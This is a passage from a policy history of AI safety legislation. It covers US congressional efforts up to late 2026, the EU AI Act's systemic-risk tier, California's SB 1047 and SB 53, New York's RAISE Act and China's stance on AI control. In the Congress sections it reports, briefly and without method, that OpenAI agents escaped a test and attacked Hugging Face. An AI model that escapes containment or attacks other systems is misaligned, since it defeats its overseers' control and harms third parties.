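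The format annoyed senators from both parties. Elizabeth Warren objected to letting technology executives avoid public questions, and Hawley stayed away from what he called a cocktail party for big tech. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall that they wrote to Schumer in June 2023 to object to off-the-record meetings, and they blame the secrecy for a lost opportunity. They may be right that open sessions would have built more public support, but Blumenthal and Hawley worked in public on the same subject that year without getting a law passed.

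### The roadmap and the Romney plan

Schumer's group published its conclusions on 15 May 2024 as a "roadmap". The most specific request was for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defence. On catastrophic risk, the senators asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release. They also asked them to define AGI better, assess how likely and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy. By the four degrees of uptake, the Senate had mentioned the risk and asked others to assess it.

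A month earlier, the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King had sent the group a more specific plan. It addressed only "extreme risks", meaning help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, if they were broadly capable or built for a dangerous field such as bioengineering. Developers would have to notify the government while building such a model and get a licence before releasing it. The senators left open whether a new agency, an existing department or a committee of several departments should be in charge.

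Romney's group introduced a bill in December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended and its unfinished bills lapsed. Romney then retired. The bill had sponsors from both parties and didn't list superintelligence among the dangers, so its failure suggests that keeping the subject to weapons wasn't enough to get Congress to act.

### Committees, states and China

Several committees have jurisdiction over AI. Blumenthal and Hawley worked from Judiciary, but the Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST, approved its own bills in July 2024. One would have given the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis, and another, from the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have required reports on risky systems. Neither got a vote in the full Senate. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to write the institute's successor, CAISI, into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal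 AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By then the government had operated an AI testing body for more than two years without a statute authorizing it.

Congress has disagreed most sharply over state AI laws, which AI companies and many Republicans want to override with a single national standard. In May 2025 the House voted to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but failed to get it through Congress.

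Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a more limited override of state laws. Their draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A deal is difficult because each side wants the other to concede first. Safety advocates won't give up state laws for a weak federal one, and many who want to override the states prefer a weak federal law.

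Rivalry with China gives opponents of a safety law their main argument, that rules would make America lose its lead, but it can also help the case for one. It has introduced the risk of losing control of AI to members who might never have attended a hearing on the subject. On 25 June 2025 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Jack Clark of Anthropic testified that he expected extremely powerful systems within about eighteen months. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an AI that the whole world would then have to contend with. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on a bill to require AGI to obey the law and human values.

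### Counting the members who take AGI seriously

In January 2026 an independent researcher tried to measure the attention that all members of Congress paid to AI. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how worried they were about a danger to humanity as a whole, and how far competition with China shaped their views. The researcher plotted the scores against a standard measure of political ideology. The project cost about $300.

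The search found no substantial quotations on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. About 20 members of Congress, roughly 4 per cent, seemed to take AGI seriously. They were split nearly evenly between Republicans and Democrats, and their scores showed no clear relation to ideology.

Members' fears varied by party. Of the 21 members on the published list, seven worried mainly or only about losing a race to China, and six of those seven were Republicans. The members with the strongest fears for humanity were mostly Democrats, though they included Hawley, a Republican. Three of the members most concerned about safety had technical backgrounds: Bill Foster, a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s; Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree; and Don Beyer, who began a master's in machine learning in his seventies.

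The figures are rough. Dan Crenshaw seems to have made the list because he interviewed Yudkowsky on his podcast in 2023. Eric Burlison made it for calling AI one of the century's most consequential technologies, a view that doesn't require believing in AGI. The analysis classed Elissa Slotkin as unconcerned with safety, although she had compared the questions AI raises to those of nuclear weapons. The researcher checked many quotations but only a sample of the scores, found at least one small mistake, and warned that the scores were noisy. Members who say nothing in public may also be working on the subject in private. Still, even if the true number were twice as high, more than nine in ten members would have shown no serious public interest in AGI at the start of 2026.

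### A summer of escaped agents

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents, which became public in July 2026, fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better than ChatGPT's release had. It was sudden, unusual and harmful, and OpenAI had not chosen the date. The fit isn't perfect, since the victim was a technology company rather than a town or a coastline, and nobody died.

Some members reacted within days. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models, which its sponsors presented as a response to the attack. On 23 July, Obernolte and his co-sponsors also introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would set up a system of audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte,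 Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan had circulated their draft seven weeks earlier, so this bill did not originate as a response to the attack.

The attack changed what members wanted to put in the FRONTIER Act. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for new language on containing models and for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Congressional leaders did not join his push.

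### Three weeks in September

Congress became alarmed only after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. On 8 September Coxon, who had left after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action by that Friday. The Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session, and Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee.

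Klobuchar was already negotiating a bill with Thune, now the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported disagreements over how far the bill should go, but still described it as the most likely route to action that year.

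The terms under discussion were strong by the standards of 2023. Senate aides told Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that companies would have to design safe products and that federal courts would play some part in enforcement. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was meeting a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the government could stop a release and that the draft would override state AI laws.

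It had plenty of competition. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found several bills from both parties and no critical mass behind any of them. These were the main options that month:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Klobuchar, Thune, Cruz | Impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models |
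| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Require risk plans and audits; override some state laws for three years |
| AI evaluation bill (S. 2938) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
| House kill-switch bill | Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Require an off switch and let the homeland security department order shutdowns |
| Senate kill-switch bill | Kennedy | Require an off switch that companies control |
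| Superintelligence ban | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence for good and create a Department of AI |

On 23 September, Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill they had promised in the first week of alarm (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Hawley and Blumenthal, who had introduced their own bill a year earlier, now cited the summer's events in asking for a vote. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm such agents could do.

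Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said on 15 September that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that a moratorium would lose the United States its lead over China. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies. Trump had called the danger a "hoax" the day before. Thune was still working with Klobuchar but doubted their bill would gain support, and several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that day.

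When Coxon's warning began to circulate in Congress, the House had four working days left before a six-week break for the midterm elections. Most Senate legislation needs 60 votes, so Klobuchar needed Republicans. She also risked losing Democrats such as Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, who was outside the talks and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

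Outside groups took the same position on the states. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) signed a letter to the Senate on 16 September that described the most advanced systems as a catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risk. The signatories wanted compulsory government standards and independent audits, with states free to go further. They included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The risk of extinction had divided safety campaigners from many critics of the technology industry in 2023, but groups with very different priorities had now signed a letter warning of it.

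Kennedy planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass his kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, the fastest route but one that any senator can block. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), he said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, and probably until the new Congress met.

On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that there would be no committee vote before the election because the two parties had not agreed on a text. The same day, Trump signed his voluntary accord with technology leaders, which was close to what Johnson had said he preferred.

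### Faster than 2023, with the same result

In 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley released a one-page framework sixteen weeks after Altman's testimony, and Schumer's group took a year to produce its roadmap. In 2026, the press reported the terms of a possible law within a week of Coxon's warning, but the talks had stalled two weeks later.

Senators moved quickly mostly because they could draw on earlier work. Thune and Klobuchar were building on their bill from the previous Congress, and the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill already existed. This fits Kingdon's account, in which proposals usually exist before there is a political opportunity to pass them. The politics was worse than in 2023, though, because the president and the Speaker didn't want the drafts that senators had by September 2026. In 2023, Biden had wanted Congress to legislate and Schumer controlled the Senate's timetable,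 but senators had outlines rather than a finished bill.

The focusing-event explanation fits only moderately well here. The attack on Hugging Face led to one new bill and some proposed amendments, but the panic came seven weeks later, after an insider's warning that reported no new incident. If visible harm were what moved Congress, the attack should have caused the panic. The warning may have worked so well because the incidents had come first. In 2016 a committee could answer Hawking by saying that the technology was far away, but senators could not easily say that after agents had broken out of a test. One senior House Democrat still dismissed Coxon's prediction, telling Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong."

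It is too early to say that the incidents failed to produce a law. Congress passed a gun safety law a month after the Uvalde school shooting of May 2022, but it took seventeen months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill. Seventeen months from July 2026 would be December 2027, which is within the two years over which Birkland looked for effects.

### After the November elections

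Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. In exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined two subjects, so the result groups voters angry about electricity bills with those afraid of extinction. Even so, AI had become an election issue, which it had not been in 2023.

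AI also became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. On 19 November Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released a letter to the two candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained that the Senate was acting too slowly. He asked for independent evaluation of AI companies and a select committee with its own resources. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, the process behind I. J. Good's intelligence explosion.

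Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations, legal liability for developers and a joint House-Senate committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). A new committee could avoid the old disputes over jurisdiction or create another one. House Democrats have discussed a similar panel, but some members privately fear it would intrude on their own committees. The Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong liked the idea because it would require other people's staff to learn about AI.

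Schumer was elected Senate majority leader on 1 December, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Three days later, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported that Democrats thought the pace of AI demanded action. According to Hickenlooper's letter, Democrats could hold at most 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need. Trump can also veto any bill they pass, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

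## Two bills compared: the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047

While Congress held hearings, legislatures in the European Union and California each passed a bill on powerful AI. The EU's AI Act began as a law about AI products, and negotiators added provisions on catastrophic risk only in the last months of talks. California's SB 1047 was about catastrophic risk from the start. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 about eight weeks later.

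### A law about uses

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses, set requirements for "high-risk" ones such as choosing between job applicants, and left most of the rest alone. EU product law usually works this way, with a manufacturer stating what a machine is for and inspectors checking that it is safe for that purpose.

Large language models have no single purpose to check. The same model can write a poem, rank job applications or explain how to grow a virus, whether or not its developer planned for these uses. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compared fitting such models into the act to putting a square peg in a round hole. According to DataEthics, the Commission had at first left these models out.

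The Future of Life Institute began working on the act early, publishing its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* in August 2021. In November, Slovenia, which was chairing the Council of member states, drafted an article on general-purpose systems that left most duties with the companies adapting them. The institute wanted those duties to fall on the original developers. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) proposed requiring developers to assess foreseeable misuse, keep looking for new risks and have an outside body check each system before sale.

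The Future of Life Institute's founders wanted to prevent human extinction, but its lobbyists in Brussels barely mentioned it. They argued that one flaw in a model would spread to every product built on it, and that small European firms couldn't inspect an American company's system. The institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) gave examples that included anti-Muslim bias and a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that had told someone to commit suicide. In October 2022 ten civil society groups, including the digital-rights organisations EDRi and Access Now, made a similar case in an open letter that the institute published (Open Future, *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, 2022). These groups usually campaign against surveillance and discrimination, and they could support the rules without taking a view on superintelligence.

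AI companies wanted the regulatory burden to fall instead on businesses that applied a model to a risky use. OpenAI staff met Commission officials in June 2022, and that September the company sent them a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not "by itself" a high-risk system. Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper and reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that Microsoft and Google had taken the same position on who should bear the burden.

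In December the Council agreed that some high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to work out the details later. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, blamed the delay on company lobbying. Even so, member states had been discussing general-purpose AI for a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

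### ChatGPT arrives mid-negotiation

According to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter's *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024), ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. It had the most effect in the European Parliament, which hadn't yet settled its position. In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating any system that wrote complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative who had earlier suggested a definition of general-purpose AI, objected that this would cover many activities that weren't risky at all.

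The following month, the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and other researchers argued that the AI Act must cover general-purpose AI, and more than 50 people and organisations signed in support. Although Gebru had just criticised the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, she agreed with the institute that the act should cover these models.

In June the Parliament settled on separate duties for foundation models under the act, lighter than the high-risk rules. Developers would have to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The list didn't include weapons or loss of control.

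In 2023, the Future of Life Institute made the argument about catastrophic risk that it had avoided a year earlier. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, opened with warnings from eminent AI researchers and cited Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. They argued that AI could help groups outside government develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons cheaply. They still discussed bias and small businesses. Hinton and the signatories of the extinction statement had evidently made it easier to talk about catastrophe in Brussels.

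On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, read the extinction statement to the Parliament in an annual address that also covered farming, inflation and Chinese electric cars (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). The speech shows that she took the warning seriously, but her proposals were milder than the statement. She asked legislators to adopt the AI Act quickly, called for a global panel of experts and offered AI start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers. She did not ask for any new rule about dangerous models. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who criticise the whole idea of existential risk from AI, cite the speech as a sign that the idea was already shaping policy.

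A month later, representatives of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission were discussing such a rule in private "trilogues", the meetings held to agree on a final text. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), they were considering a top tier for "very capable foundation models", whose abilities "may not yet be fully understood". Independent auditors would check these models regularly. The Future Society estimated that about ten developers would fall into the tier.

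Negotiators probably liked the tier partly because it put the strictest duties on a few rich companies, most of them American, and spared European start-ups. Microsoft supported a version of it, telling governments that the act should cover only the most capable models. Google opposed the tier, which it compared to regulating how a car is built instead of crash-testing it.

### France, Germany and Italy object

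In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules for foundation models. France had high hopes for Mistral, a Paris start-up that had raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding. Germany had more modest hopes for its own start-up, Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, said the Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models.

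The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper. Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reported that they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first. Developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits. Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, said Europe had to regulate applications rather than the technology if it wanted to compete with the best.

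All three governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration less than three weeks earlier. It warned of catastrophic harm but required nothing of them, whereas the law they resisted would have imposed duties on Mistral.

The Parliament's negotiators walked out of one meeting, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) warned that the three governments' change of mind could endanger the entire act. The Commission then offered a compromise that weakened the rules but kept the tiers. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. The Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

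### What the top tier requires

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

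A model belongs to the top tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can add a model below that threshold or change the threshold itself. The threshold is one-tenth of the one in Biden's executive order. Epoch AI estimates that two models announced in 2023, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, were above the European threshold but well below the American one, so the EU had written rules for models that people were already using.

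The EU AI Act mentions loss of control in its preamble. Recital 110 lists systemic risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The list also includes discrimination and disinformation. Recitals create no duties of their own, but officials and judges use them to interpret the act's articles.

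The phrase about control comes word for word from the Bletchley Declaration. Much of the rest closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published two days before the Bletchley summit. Britain had no vote on the AI Act, but the Commission and several member states signed the declaration at its summit five weeks before the deal in December 2023. This gave the negotiators agreed language on loss of control that they could copy. In 2019, by contrast, the Commission's own expert group had put AGI in a footnote because its members couldn't agree on it.

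### A bill about catastrophe

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill and help write it. SB 1047 had three such sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation behind the extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with AI; and Economic Security California Action, which worked mainly on inequality and corporate power.

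In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered modified versions of those models if the changes were themselves large and expensive. Developers would have had to guard against "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
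- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. The state attorney general would have received the safety plans and could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

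Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter who blogs as thezvi, summarised most of this as having a policy, telling the state what it is and then following it. That understates how strict the bill was, because a company could have followed its own policy perfectly and still faced a lawsuit if the policy was unreasonable and people died.

### Supporters and opponents

Wiener softened the bill in August 2024, largely in response to a letter from Anthropic. He dropped a proposed agency and kept only a board, and he removed criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The attorney general could no longer seek damages for poor safety practices before harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it.

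OpenAI opposed even the amended bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Sam Altman had asked Congress to require licenses for powerful models fifteen months earlier, but Congress had not passed such a law, so leaving the rules to the federal government meant having none in practice.

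Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed it too, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, fearing that it would discourage developers from sharing their models openly. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 employees of leading AI companies supported it. Safety campaigners and trade unionists had disagreed over the Bletchley summit a year earlier.

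The bill passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 48 to 16, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry to defeat it. After the votes, the bill needed only the governor's approval.

### Newsom's reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, the day before his deadline (Newsom 2024). He objected mainly to regulating models by cost and computation. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one, so the bill could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, so a large model doing something trivial would face strict standards. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

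Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the argument that a state had no role in regulating threats to national security. He promised to work on further legislation.

Newsom's point about small models is partly right. Someone could train a dangerous biology model for far less than $100 million, which is why Biden's order had a separate, much lower threshold for models trained on biological data. But this is a reason to add small models to the bill, and the veto left the large ones uncovered too. His complaint about context has the same weakness as Wissing's earlier one in Germany. A model that can help someone design a pathogen can do so whether its developer sells it as a hospital tool or a writing aid.

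### Why one survived and the other didn't

The difference in procedure probably mattered most. The French, German and Italian governments wanted an AI Act and couldn't strike out only the chapter they disliked. With European elections six months away, holding out might have lost them a law that had taken more than two years to negotiate. Newsom, by contrast, could veto SB 1047 and still claim to be regulating AI, because by his own count he had signed over a dozen bills on its "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. Lawmakers could have overridden him with two-thirds of each house, but the bill had received 48 votes in the Assembly, six too few, and California's legislature hadn't overridden a governor in more than forty years.

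Timing also helped the European rules. Negotiators agreed on the top tier in the same autumn as Biden's order and the Bletchley summit, when leaders were competing to appear serious about frontier AI. SB 1047 reached Newsom's desk almost a year later, and there had been no recent disaster that would have made a veto embarrassing.

Companies lobbied hard in both places, so the presence of lobbying can't explain the difference. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI reported by members of the European Parliament in 2023, 185 of them with companies or trade associations. For senior Commission officials, the figure was 84 out of 97. The companies got the Parliament to drop its plan to treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default, but Google failed to get the top tier removed.

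Where the companies are based may matter more. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Most EU governments had no frontier developer to protect, and the two that led the resistance, France and Germany, had promising start-ups. If this is right, the governments with the most power to regulate frontier AI are the most reluctant to use it.

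SB 1047 was also much more visible than the EU's top tier, which took up a few articles in a law of 113. Opponents of the idea of AI catastrophe had no separate bill to campaign against in the EU, whereas SB 1047 was widely understood to be about catastrophic risk. Bareis and colleagues call its framing alarmist and cite critics who think such bills distract legislators from present harms. That worry is reasonable in general, but this doesn't seem to have happened in Sacramento, where Newsom signed bills on present harms the same September he vetoed SB 1047.

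### The EU's rules after 2024

Under the AI Act, a code of practice would explain how developers could meet their new duties. The Commission appointed independent experts to write it, and in autumn 2024 made Bengio chair of a working group. Companies pressed for changes throughout. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

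The final code of July 2025 nevertheless requires developers who sign its safety chapter to always examine four catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider whether a model threatens fundamental rights, but discrimination is not on the compulsory list. The digital-rights groups that had campaigned to include general-purpose models in the act therefore got less from the code than the Future of Life Institute did.

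Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but the act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign. OpenAI (2026) says it was the first American developer to sign. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

In 2026 the EU loosened the AI Act through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July. The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. They did not change the top tier, and the European Commission's *Article 51* still has the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In an analysis listed in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026), Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that the proposals echoed the demands of large technology companies.

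The act's rules for systemic-risk models, which legislators added last, have been in effect since 2025, while its rules for high-risk systems, the Commission's main concern in 2021, have not yet taken effect. The difference may have more to do with the number of companies affected than with any judgement about danger. The high-risk rules cover employers, banks and manufacturers across Europe, whereas Commission guidance describes the developers of systemic-risk models as "a handful of companies", most of which had already signed the code of practice.

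### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

On the day of the veto, the three sponsors of SB 1047 committed themselves to further legislation in a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on it, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended making companies disclose more about their safety practices, protecting whistleblowers and collecting reports of incidents. Wiener put these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

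| | EU top tier | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁵ operations, or named by the Commission | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Scale of harm | No fixed number | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
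| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside checks | Expected under the code, with exceptions | Yearly audit | None required |
| Ability to shut down | Not specified | Required | Not required |
| Reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
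| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. It requires developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model evades their control, but it doesn't let the state block a release for being too risky.

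The later law, SB 53, also casts doubt on Newsom's main reason for the veto. It covers models above the same threshold of training computation as SB 1047, regardless of where people use them. Newsom may have changed his mind, since his expert group had by then accepted computation as a useful first filter. But SB 53 dropped the provisions that could have cost companies most, above all the duty of care and the liability that came with it. This suggests that those provisions had troubled him more than the threshold.

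New York followed a similar path more quickly. In June 2025, its legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. Like SB 1047, it would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced much of the text with rules close to California's. New York kept a tighter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

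SB 1047 prepared the way for these laws. Wiener reused its computation threshold, whistleblower protections and plan for a public computing cluster, and the New York sponsors borrowed the term "critical harm". The dispute had also shown Wiener which provisions companies would fight hardest. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 before it passed. In Kingdon's terms, the veto sent the proposal back to the policy stream, where specialists narrowed it until a governor would accept it.

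Newsom had also committed in his veto message to acting before a catastrophe. He would have found it hard to explain rejecting a second, milder bill after his own experts had recommended much of its content.

European law also made SB 53 easier to accept. By September 2025 the EU already required risk assessments and incident reports from the largest developers, so SB 53 added little that they weren't already preparing. That August, OpenAI had suggested to Newsom that California treat companies that signed the EU's code as complying with the state's rules. California might have passed a transparency law without SB 1047, but legislators would have had to start drafting it in 2025, without an existing bill to cut down or a promise from the governor.

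## China, the United Nations and the summits after Bletchley

California and the EU can make rules only for companies that do business there, but a dangerous model could come from anywhere. People who feared a catastrophe therefore wanted other governments to share the concern, especially China's, whose companies were building the strongest models outside the United States. Some members of Rishi Sunak's party objected when he invited China to Bletchley in 2023. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke there on the first morning, and China endorsed the Declaration.

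### What Beijing meant by safety

Two weeks earlier, on 18 October, Xi Jinping had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum for countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. In it, China asked developers to keep AI under human control at all times, proposed testing systems according to their level of risk, and called for joint work against misuse by terrorists, but it did not mention extinction. China also objected to technological monopolies and to "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, a complaint about American chip controls.

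China's demand for human control of AI predated the warnings of 2023. An expert committee under the science ministry included it in a set of ethical norms in September 2021, the same month that Britain's AI strategy mentioned non-aligned AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, told officials to value the development of AGI and to guard against risks.

The most authoritative statement came in July 2024, when the party's Central Committee held its third plenum, a meeting that sets economic policy for years ahead. Its more than 300 reforms included a promise to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The promise appears in the chapter on national security, in a passage that also covers food, medicines, workplace accidents and biological hazards. The Chinese word used, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so the promise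 could refer to stopping a rogue model or to stopping a chatbot from discussing Tiananmen Square. A study guide for party officials suggested the first meaning, describing AI as a matter of humanity's fate and saying it should be kept controllable. Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, judged that August that safety had risen among Beijing's priorities but remained tied up with geopolitical competition and the wish to advance the technology.

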